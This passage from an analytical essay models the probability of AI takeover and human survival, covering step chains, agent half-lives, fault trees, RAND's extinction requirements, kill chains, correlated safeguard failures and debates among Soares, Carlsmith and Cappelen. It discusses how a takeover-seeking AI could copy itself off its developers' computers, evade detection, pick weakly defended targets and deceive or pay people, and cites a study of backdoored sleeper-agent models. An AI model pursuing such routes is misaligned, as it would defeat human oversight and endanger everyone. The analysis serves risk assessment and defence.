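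These results are close to an extreme case of the hidden-factor model for a forecaster who doesn't know which kind of AI will make the attempt. If an AI like GPT-5.6 Sol and one like GPT-6 Astra are equally likely to be the one attempting it, the chance of success is about 50%, and the number of steps barely affects that chance. Takeover forecasters are in a similar position, because nobody knows how capable the AI will be.

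However, all of these steps involve attacking computers, and skill at that may not carry over as well to persuading officials, running a laboratory or keeping factories supplied. Even within computer security, it doesn't carry over perfectly. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short, separate tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. Some steps also depend heavily on things other than the AI's ability, such as how long an experiment takes or whether a government still controls the power supply.

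### The half-life of an AI agent

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task by how long a human needs to do it, then estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In its 2025 analysis of 170 tasks, mostly in software, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human 59 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple rule fitted these results fairly well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Each AI then has a half-life:

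P(success) = ½ ^ (length of task ÷ half-life)

An AI with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The rule also predicts that the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He thought the pattern probably arose because a long task consists of many smaller ones, failing any of them ruins the whole, and AI systems were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

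Even if a plan needs every step to succeed, and success at one step does nothing to make the next more likely, its chance of working can rise quickly. An AI with a half-life of one hour would complete a 20-hour plan about once in a million attempts, which seems to favour the sceptic. But the half-life has been growing fast, and each time it doubles, the chance of completing any given task rises to its square root, so 1% becomes 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75%. METR's 2025 data showed a doubling every seven months, and AISI calculates that METR's results since late 2024 imply one every 4.2 months. At the faster pace, a plan could go from a 1% chance to a 75% chance in about 17 months.

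In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which allowed the failure rate to rise or fall during a task and showed it falling for every model. Newer models had improved by failing less often throughout a task, with little change in how steeply the rate fell as the task went on.

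A falling failure rate makes a large difference on long tasks. If an AI succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate would give it a 0.4% chance of completing an eight-hour task, while the falling rate that Ord now considers typical of AI would give it about 9%. Human failure rates fell faster, so a person with the same record on one-hour tasks would have about a 22% chance.

The later analysis seems to show that an AI that has survived the early part of a task is more likely to survive the next part. This could happen in two ways. The AI may become more reliable as it works, perhaps because it comes to understand the problem. Or the tasks may differ in difficulty, so that the AI fails early on the hard ones and only the easy ones are left. In the five-step model, the failure rate likewise falls from 40% at the first step to 11% at the fifth, even though neither kind of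 AI changes. Ord had raised the possibility that differences in task difficulty explain the pattern in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show whether success at one step makes the next more likely. The same curve could come from tasks on which the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises as the task goes on, as long as some tasks are sufficiently harder than others. Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these cases. An AI would often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next if failures were mostly bad luck, but would tend to get the same result every time if they mostly reflected the task's difficulty.

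Zhao reanalysed METR's data in this way and found no good evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer one, a comparison limited to attempts made at different times gave the same result for three of the five models it could cover. The analysis depends on several assumptions, including that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task.

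Zhao then tested that assumption and found that it can fail. The test used chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. When the chain had 24 steps, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800. The main cause was the longer list of numbers in the instructions. A second model, from another company, had an even larger drop on longer chains.

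These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier systems. But the hidden-factor model leaves out this kind of dependence, which lowers the AI's chance of success. A step that an AI can do reliably in isolation may be harder as part of a large plan.

### Recovering from mistakes

All these calculations become more favourable to the AI if a failed step doesn't end the attempt. Noticing mistakes can then matter as much as avoiding them. An AI with a 90% chance at each of 32 independent steps has only a 3% chance of completing them all. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once with the same odds, its chance at each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all 32 rises to 72%. If it notices only half of its failures, its chance of completing them all is 16%.

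A second attempt helps much less if the first failed because the AI can't do the step at all than if it failed through bad luck. The failures that remain after retrying therefore depend even more on ability and difficulty, the factors that steps are likely to share.

Zhao's experiment shows another way to recover. When the model received the correct answer to step 24 and did the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the level for a short chain. An AI could similarly split a long plan into short tasks for fresh copies of itself, but someone or something has to check each result before passing it on. Checking is easy for arithmetic and often for software, since the program either works or it doesn't. It is much harder to check whether an official is really persuaded or whether an investigator has quietly noticed a payment.

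Recent systems are getting better at tasks that require recovering from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a set of simulated attacks in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover. Average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Better recovery probably explains some of the increase, but the scores don't separate its effect from that of greater skill at the individual steps.

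### Defenders who notice and learn

The simulated networks leave out most of what would make a real attempt dangerous for the attacker. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The model starts with access to the network, which was built to contain a path to the goal. Zero Energy is more realistic, but it had no security team watching either, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that would normally restrict these models.

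In a real attempt, people may shut the AI down after detecting a single step. If each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of exposing the attempt, the AI has a 48% chance of being caught before the end, even if it never fails at anything else. Retrying a step increases that risk, because someone could notice each retry.

The quality of the defence is a hidden factor too. Suppose that half of all targets detect 10% of an attacker's steps and the other half detect 0.1%. Applying the average detection rate to every step gives the attacker a 19% chance of getting through 32 steps unnoticed, but the actual chance is 50%, nearly all of it from the badly defended half. An AI that could identify the badly defended targets and choose one of them would do better still.

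Defenders who learn *during* the attempt have the opposite effect, because each success by the AI makes its next step harder. If each step the AI completes in the five-step plan puts people more on guard and lowers its chance at the next by ten percentage points, the capable AI's chances at the five steps are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. It then completes the plan 15% of the time instead of 59%, and the weak AI never completes it. The overall chance falls from 30% to 8%, which is about the result of multiplying the original averages.

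How much people can learn depends on how long the plan takes and how much of it they can see. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would leave a security team little time to work out what was happening and respond. A plan that required new factories or a series of laboratory experiments would give governments and companies months or years to react, if they recognised the early steps as part of the plan.

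## Whether the alternative routes share the same requirements

If ten routes to power all begin with the same difficult step, they give an AI little more chance of success than one route would. But a long plan is less likely to fail than its length suggests if the AI has a substitute for every step. Counting routes or steps is therefore not much use without knowing which requirements the routes share.

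Three routes with a 20% chance each give a 49% chance that at least one works, if they are independent. Suppose instead that they all start with the same step, such as the AI copying itself onto computers that its developers don't control. It has a 30% chance of managing that, and each route then works two times in three, independently of the others. Each route still has a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 29%:

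0.3 × (1 − ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓) = 0.29

Adding more routes of the same kind can never raise this above 30%, whereas ten independent routes at 20% would give 89%.

Sharing a step also changes what people should conclude when one route fails. If the routes are independent, each of the others still has a 20% chance of success. If they share the step, a forecaster who learns only that one route failed should lower that chance to about 8%, because the AI probably failed at the shared step.

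A shared requirement protects people only if it is hard to meet. Every AI needs electricity, for example, but that does little to prevent a takeover while people are eager to supply it. If the AI in the example had a 95% chance of completing the shared step, the limit on its overall chance of success would be 95% instead of 30%.

### Shared steps in a fault tree

A fault tree can combine both structures, with alternatives under a required step or a chain of steps inside one alternative. Engineers simplify such a tree by finding its *minimal cut sets*. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines these as sets of basic events that together cause the failure at the top of the tree, with no event that could be left out. If that failure is a takeover, each minimal cut set is a complete route with no unnecessary steps.

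The example has three minimal cut sets, each containing the shared step and one way of finishing. Because the shared step is in all of them, preventing it prevents every takeover in the tree. If people can't prevent it, they have to block all three ways of finishing.

Finding these sets also helps to avoid an arithmetic mistake. If someone drew the shared step three times, once under each route, and combined the routes' 20% chances as if they were independent, they would get 49% instead of 29%, even though every number in the diagram is correct. The result also depends heavily on the estimates for the basic events, which come from outside the diagram (*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, 2025).

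Standard fault trees also cannot show one event cancelling another, so in them an additional failure never makes things better. But Barrett and Baum discuss *AI enforcement*, in which one AI prevents another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The escape of a second AI could then stop the first, although the two might also cooperate.

### The alternatives in Barrett and Baum's tree

Below three of the six required conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree, the model branches into alternatives.

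| Condition | Alternatives beneath it |
|---|---|
| People create an AI able to start improving itself | An AI with roughly human-level general ability; a specialist in AI research; a design partly based on the brain; a complete emulation of a brain; some other design |
| Containment fails | Self-improvement gets past its limits, quickly or slowly; developers build no containment; the AI escapes |
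| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Nobody tries; the theory is wrong; the implementation is faulty; an adversary interferes; something else goes wrong |

One alternative route, brain emulation, itself needs every step to succeed. Researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a digital model, and run the model. If any step failed, people could still build a dangerous AI in another way. Successful containment, however, would prevent the catastrophe no matter how people had built the AI.

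It is easy to choose the wrong gate, though, and the error can greatly change the estimated probability. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as an AI gaining a decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time with the "or" and 25% of the time with the "and". The "and" fits their definition of containment better, because that definition includes any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

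The model also includes safeguards, such as review boards that examine AI projects and stop the dangerous ones. A board could act on every way of building the AI, but not equally well. Barrett and Baum suggest that it might be more effective against a brain-based design, which could need a large dedicated project, than against an AI that emerged from existing networks. It could also miss secret projects or have no authority in other countries. So a safeguard that applies to every route may still do little to block some of them.

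The same boards could require developers to build containment, so two of the six conditions depend partly on one institution. Suppose a board has an 80% chance of working well. If it does, each of the two conditions has a 10% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 90% chance. Each condition then has a 26% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 7%. The true chance that both are met is 17%, because a board that works poorly makes both likely.

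Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities to any part of their tree, since they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree is useful for finding requirements that the routes share, but not for judging how hard those requirements are to meet.

### Stages with more than one way through

Even when an attacker has to complete every stage of a plan, there may be several ways to complete a given stage. Anterola and colleagues include such alternatives in their model of biological attacks by people who have help from AI. An attacker in the model has to get through six stages, and the probability of success is the product of six conditional probabilities. Two of the stages can be completed in several ways, so for those they use the formula for independent alternatives, because counting only one way would give too low a probability.

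The formula comes without numbers, but an invented example shows how much counting the alternative routes can matter. Suppose an attacker has three ways through each of the two special stages, each way with a 20% chance of working, and a 50% chance of passing each of the other four stages. Counting only one way through each special stage gives a 0.25% chance of completing the chain. Counting all three gives about 1.5%, roughly six times as much.

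If all three ways depended on one skill that the attacker either had or lacked, having three might not help at all, and the lower figure would be right. Anterola and colleagues say experts disagree about whether the two stages have enough real substitutes to justify the formula, and that the answer may depend on the attacker. For example, a well-funded team may have three options where a beginner has one.

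The chain still offers some protection, because very good AI help at some stages may achieve little while another stage remains very hard. Anterola and colleagues describe this protection as temporary. Progress in automation could make several of the remaining hard stages easier at once.

Their model of cyberattacks has the opposite problem: its routes overlap. It adds up the harm from each kind of attack separately, although passwords stolen in one can be the starting point for another. They recommend replacing the list of attacks with a tree that shows these connections. A list of takeover routes would need the same change if, for instance, several routes relied on the AI first breaking into the same cloud provider.

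### RAND's four requirements for extinction

The clearest attempt to find requirements common to several AI disasters comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2025 three of its researchers tried to describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively be able to kill everyone. They expected to fail, because people are numerous, adaptable and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

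RAND researchers examined three ways AI might cause human extinction. They found no plausible way for it to do so with nuclear weapons, since some people would survive even if it launched every warhead in the world. They could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Powerful industrial greenhouse gases could heat the climate enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

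According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things whichever method it used, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

These are shared requirements, like those in the opening example. Improving one of the three methods, or adding a fourth with the same needs, wouldn't help an AI that depended on human technicians to keep its power on. But the report notes that a capable actor might combine the methods, so that one killed people who had survived another. An AI might therefore succeed even if no single method was enough, and a tree with three separate routes would leave out that possibility.

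A takeover doesn't require extinction, and two of RAND's four requirements largely disappear without it. An AI that wants control doesn't need to want everyone dead, and it could keep people alive to run the power stations. The table applies RAND's list to two kinds of takeover that its researchers did not study.

| RAND's requirement | Takeover by force or threats | Gradual handover of authority |
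|---|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | Not needed, but the AI must seek control | Not needed |
| Control of physical systems | Enough to make threats credible | People may grant it willingly |
| Persuasion and concealment | Probably needed until the AI is strong | Partly, if people would otherwise take authority back |
| Operating without people | Not needed if people keep working | Not needed |

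The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

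The death toll in Rotterdam is a poor measure of how hard conquest is, because the German army had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. An AI without comparable means of coercion couldn't expect the same result from killing 0.01% of a population. But the Observatory is right that RAND's findings don't set an upper limit on the risk of takeover. They don't even set a firm one on the risk of extinction, since an AI in control of society would find the second and third requirements much easier to meet.

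The third requirement is also easier to meet than its single line in a list suggests. The Observatory mentions that an AI might steal money and hire people, and Vermeer's list allows for deceiving them. Either could replace honest persuasion, so there can be several ways to meet a shared requirement. Defenders who stop the AI from lying to people haven't stopped it from meeting this one if it can still pay them.

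### One way in, one link to break

Two sayings in computer security seem to contradict each other. One is that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while the defender has to guard them all. The other is that an attacker has to get every step right, while the defender needs to stop only one.

The second saying comes largely from the *kill chain*, a military idea that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted to computer attacks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They divided an attack into seven phases, in which the attacker researches a target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, gets its code to run, installs a lasting way in, sets up remote control, and finally does what the attack was for. They wrote that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", and concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage.

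Both sayings can be true of the same attack. An attacker must complete every phase, but can complete most of them in more than one way. The attackers that Lockheed Martin observed between 2004 and 2010 mostly delivered their files through email attachments, websites or USB drives. To stop an attack at the delivery phase, a defender has to block every available method, not just email.

Repetition also favours the attacker. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will get through. Hutchins and colleagues knew that attackers would keep trying, but argued that it is impractical for them to change everything each time, so defenders can learn to recognise the tools they reuse.

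In one example, a group of attackers tried three times over seven months, and their persistence worked against them because the attempts had something in common. In December the defenders blocked the delivery of the attackers' file and discovered that they had a new exploit, code that used an unknown software flaw. In March the attackers changed how they prepared and delivered the file, which got them past the earlier defences, but they reused the exploit and failed again. By June the defenders had protection at several phases of the attack.

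Copies of one AI model might also use the same methods as each other. If investigators caught one copy hiding its activity, they could look for the same signs in all the others. But defenders can only learn from an attempt if they survive it and discover how it worked. People who had permanently lost control couldn't use what they learned to improve their security, as a company can after losing some files. An AI might also be better than human attackers at changing its methods, which would make its attempts more nearly independent.

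The opening example shows when it is more effective to concentrate on a shared step. The table gives the AI's chance of success after different defensive measures.

| Measure | Three independent routes | Three routes with a shared first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 29% |
| Block one route | 36% | 27% |
| Block two routes | 20% | 20% |
| Halve the chance of the shared step | Not applicable | 14% |

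When the routes share a step, blocking one route achieves very little, because an AI that gets past that step can usually use another. Halving the chance that the AI gets past the shared step does more than completely blocking two of the three routes. If the routes share no step, defenders have to block them one by one, starting with those that the AI is likely to take or that are easy to block.

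It is hard to know whether all the routes share a given step. Some don't require the AI to escape, since in two of Sotala's scenarios people release it voluntarily or follow its advice while it stays confined. An AI that seeks control is a better candidate for a shared requirement because every deliberate takeover needs one, but people could also gradually hand authority to systems that never sought it. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly warn that blocking an essential transition reduces the risk of one pathway, but that nobody can draw a conclusion about the overall risk without checking for alternatives and shared weaknesses.

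### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

Defenders' safeguards can also share requirements, in which case adding more may achieve little. AI companies increasingly rely on *defence in depth*, using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate what ten safeguards would achieve if each failed 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten always failed in the same circumstances, they would fail together 10% of the time, and the other nine would add no protection to the first.

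Even a rare shared cause of failure can make total failure much more likely. Suppose each of the ten safeguards still fails 10% of the time, but one percentage point of that comes from an event that disables all ten, such as an AI getting control of the computers they run on. The chance of total failure is then at least 1%, a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent. Adding another hundred safeguards with the same weakness wouldn't bring it below 1%.

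Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, having AI systems debate each other, and altering a model's internal representations. They considered seven general conditions that might make the techniques fail. For example, developers might be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a safer system, such as worse performance, or AI capabilities might suddenly jump beyond the level at which a technique works. They tentatively concluded that many of these conditions would affect several techniques, though there were also notable differences between the techniques.

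Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, so it can show that two techniques share a weakness without showing how often that weakness would make both fail. They cite some experimental evidence that techniques can fail together, from a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The study trained language models with a *backdoor*, meaning the models misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared in their instructions. Training on human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against deliberately provoked misbehaviour could all leave the backdoor in place, even in combination. The researchers planted the flaw on purpose, so the result shows that joint failure is possible but not that it is common.

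Dung and Mai left out safety testing, monitoring and regulation, which may fail for different reasons. They think research should often favour a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it is less reliable. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails independently 40% of the time reduces the risk to 4%, while adding one that fails in exactly the same cases leaves it at 10%.

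## Whether human survival is the outcome that needs everything to go right

Suppose humanity survives advanced AI only if six conditions all hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do. The chance of survival is then about 26%, and the risk of catastrophe is about 74%. If catastrophe is instead the outcome that needs six such conditions, the risk of catastrophe is only 26%. The same modest doubt about each condition can therefore imply a high or low risk, depending on which outcome is assumed to need all six.

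### Fifteen things that have to go right

Soares thinks humanity survives only if several things all go right. Several people had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to perform one difficult feat after another to reach a catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) replied that most possible futures end in ruin and that avoiding it is the difficult feat. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%, and lists what he thinks has to go right.

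| Area | Conditions for survival |
|---|---|
| The world | Some way of using an early AGI would stop others from destroying the world; a leading organisation knows and accepts it; a leading organisation has time to build, align and deploy its system; no government prevents this by acting foolishly |
| Alignment research | Researchers' work is central to how developers build and deploy AGI; they see every lethal problem in time; they work productively; they can build on each other's results or have a lot of time; they do much of the work without an AGI to study, or the world holds off deploying a misaligned one until they finish |
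| The developer | The team cares about alignment in the right way; managers can tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure; staff notice warning signs; the team doesn't split up and spread the technology; it doesn't leak the technology; it doesn't leak the earlier insights that gave it a lead |

Soares adds that having enough time probably requires either that for several years only one organisation can build AGI, or that all those able to build it are cautious and avoid pressuring each other.

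If the table's 15 conditions were independent, an 85% chance of meeting each would give humanity a 9% chance of meeting them all. But Soares doesn't multiply them. He calls the list a toy model and says some conditions can make up for others, since a very good technical solution might work even for a badly run team. People might also avoid the alignment problem, for example by learning to emulate human brains first.

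He also anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation that can meet one is more likely to meet the others. Listing more problems therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there is a 10% chance that people will be competent enough to do everything on the list, the chance of survival is at least 10%, whether the list has 15 items or 50.

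The length of the list therefore matters much less than it seems to. Soares's estimate depends mostly on his expectation that people will handle AI badly, and he says his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

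The forecaster Nuño Sempere complained that the post mostly states what Soares believes, describing few mechanisms and hardly considering opposing arguments, so readers can judge each condition only by how plausible it sounds. Sempere also doubted that the pandemic was the right comparison. He expected the Department of Defense to deal with threats from AGI, and thought it was much more competent than the agencies that handled COVID-19 and capable of measures such as blocking exports of chip-making equipment to China.

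Sempere's complaint is fair. One government's response to one pandemic is weak evidence for a probability above 90%, and the post gives no separate evidence for most of the conditions. They may all be necessary, but the post needs to argue that for each one. *Success without dignity*, an essay by a less pessimistic writer, describes how people might get through the transition without handling it especially well, but acknowledges that it is easy to name ways the plan could fail.

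A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list has an unstated premise, that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Bensinger replied that an AI would quickly outdo human scientists, which he thought was enough for it to win. Whoever is right, the premise needs its own probability. If there is a 95% chance that at least one of Soares's conditions for survival fails, and a 60% chance that a misaligned AI then wins, the risk of catastrophe is 57%, because catastrophe requires both steps.

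### Two chains for the same future

Soares had already used this argument against the Carlsmith report. In an appendix, Carlsmith had restated his premises positively, as reasons to expect survival, and the answer was still about a 5% risk. Soares was unimpressed. In the positive version, humanity survives if any one of the premises about danger is false, so survival has many routes. He had argued that cautious guesses about a chain of *n* stages tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, and for *n* alternatives they tend towards the rest:

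1 − 1/2ⁿ

With three alternatives that is 87.5%, and with six it is 98.4%. So after the premises were restated, the catastrophe was still the outcome that needed everything to happen.

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes an example of what Soares wanted instead. To survive to 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%), and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares chose the numbers to show what a cautious person might say if survival required every step to succeed, not as his own estimates.

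He then asked forecasters to reconcile the two chains. Someone who accepts both Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe and this 22.5% chance of survival has accounted for only 27.5% of the probability. Either catastrophe can happen in ways that Carlsmith's premises miss, or humanity can survive without meeting all three conditions, or some of the numbers are wrong.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but denied that survival needs all three. There is some chance of surviving if AGI arrives within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity has a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, and is certain to survive when all three hold, its overall chance is:

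22.5% + 77.5% × 40% = 53.5%

The 40% now matters as much as the three original numbers together, and nothing in the example helps to estimate it. Carlsmith said he wrote the positive version for a different reason. People often give a low probability to whatever claim is in front of them because they think it is virtuous to be sceptical, and stating the claims both ways is a check on that habit.

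### Safety as a state to reach

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the Carlsmith report and put the risk much higher, thought it encouraged readers to ask how likely a particular AI system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. He thought they should instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which *no* developer will deploy such a system.

Lifland compared this to playing a strategy board game. A good player aims for positions that are very likely to lead to victory, rather than only trying to avoid losing on the next turn. The final position is a world where aligned AI systems have brought the chance of anyone creating a dangerous one close to zero. A more modest position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, or the use of weaker, aligned AI systems to catch dangerous ones.

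The number of developers matters for the same reason that repeated attempts help a hacker. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does is again 64%. A reader who pictures a single careful company may find 64% absurd, and Lifland thought people were reluctant to give such high probabilities even when justified.

Carlsmith replied that Lifland's question, whether humanity reaches an excellent future, was too broad because it covers the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers people, and that his report could have said so more clearly. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but still thought forecasters needed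 to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Carlsmith's premises formally cover every developer, since they concern whether *some* deployed systems cause great damage. They also stop at 2070, so humanity could avoid the catastrophe he describes without ever reaching a permanently safe state. Lifland's criticism is therefore about the probabilities people assign to the premises, and he gave no experimental evidence that his way of asking the question produces better estimates.

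### Four barriers, any one of which is enough

Three philosophers have worked out the opposite structure in detail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), argue that humanity can survive in four main ways:

- *technical plateau*: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful;
- *cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful;
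- *alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity;
- *oversight*: some powerful AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these barriers to four biased coins. Humanity tosses each coin after the first only if the previous one landed tails, and destruction requires four tails. They calculate the risk of destruction from several imaginary forecasters' estimates. The table gives each barrier's chance of holding if the earlier ones have failed.

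| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each barrier differ by only a factor of nine. AI progress has made the idea of a technical plateau harder to defend, and anyone who rules one out but keeps the moderate optimist's other numbers gets a risk of 12.5%.

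Cappelen and colleagues want optimists to say how humanity will survive, instead of only pointing out how speculative the stories of destruction are. In a commentary, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh described their approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looking for ways out. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each barrier faces serious problems. Investment in AI is enormous, countries and companies are racing each other, people and AI systems will compete for resources, and every safety technique relies on something fallible. To keep the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working.

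Their numbers measure the risk of "destruction", which is different from the risk of takeover. "Destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. If AI systems ruled the world but people still ran their private lives, that would be a takeover, but it would count as survival.

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, so the barriers also have to last that long. A ban would have to hold for all that time, and they know of no accident that has shaped technology for so long. In their discussion of oversight, they warn that small risks add up, as they did in Harms's imagined century with superintelligent AI. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity's chance of surviving three thousand years would be only 5%.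 Humanity needs only one barrier, but that barrier has to work every year, so survival again depends on a long series of successes.

The annual risk could fall, since AI could help make AI safer. But Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to sometimes arrive before the safeguards for them. They also think developers who have a safe system will be tempted to build a more powerful one. Both tendencies are plausible, but neither shows how large the risk would be in a given century.

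### Missing barriers and barriers that depend on each other

Several philosophers published replies. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the multiplication but argues that 50% for each barrier is not a neutral starting point. We may oversee powerful AI largely by using other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods. If alignment has failed, they fail too, so oversight has a 25% chance, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. A ban can also serve as a crude form of oversight. If oversight's chance of success is split equally between methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban, and everything else, the risk rises to 10.4%.

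The equal split is arbitrary, and anyone who had properly imagined the earlier barriers failing would already have lowered the 50%. But Grossi's example shows how hard it is to imagine those failures properly, and it supports Soares's suspicion that chains make catastrophe look too unlikely.

Grossi also points out that trying to put up one barrier can weaken another. If a ban on AI research fails after many years, safety research may have fallen behind as well, leaving people less able to oversee whatever somebody builds. An AI built in defiance of the ban might also conclude that humanity is a threat to it. A list of barriers with a probability for each doesn't show these effects unless the forecaster includes them.

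Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, raises the opposite objection, that humanity may survive in some way that isn't on the list, in which case the method overestimates the risk. He suggests a world with many unaligned superhuman AI systems, each of which stops the others from taking control. A similar reason explains why no human has destroyed humanity so far. No one person has the power to do it, and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

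Adding a fifth barrier for "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of. Grossi shows how much the risk estimate depends on this guess. Giving the fifth barrier a 50% chance of holding halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%, but if "anything else" covers four separate barriers at 50% each, the risk falls to 0.4%.

Dung proposes using both methods. Lists of ways to survive tend to leave some out, so they give an upper bound on the risk. Lists of ways to be destroyed also tend to be incomplete, so they give a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is a practical form of the comparison that Soares asked for, but the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them, and they must describe the same event. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate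 optimist's 6.25% don't give a narrow range for the risk, because the first is for disempowerment by 2070 and the second is for destruction over thousands of years.

In their reply to the critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that a world of many AI systems is a fifth way to survive and agree that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might keep the friend away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Such a list would usually cover most of the possible reasons, though not necessarily all. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people have often seen guests fail to turn up but have never seen a civilisation live alongside superhuman AI.

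In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that conflicting goals don't have to end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and mostly don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, and that humans might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely to succeed.

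### Twenty-four problems at 95% each

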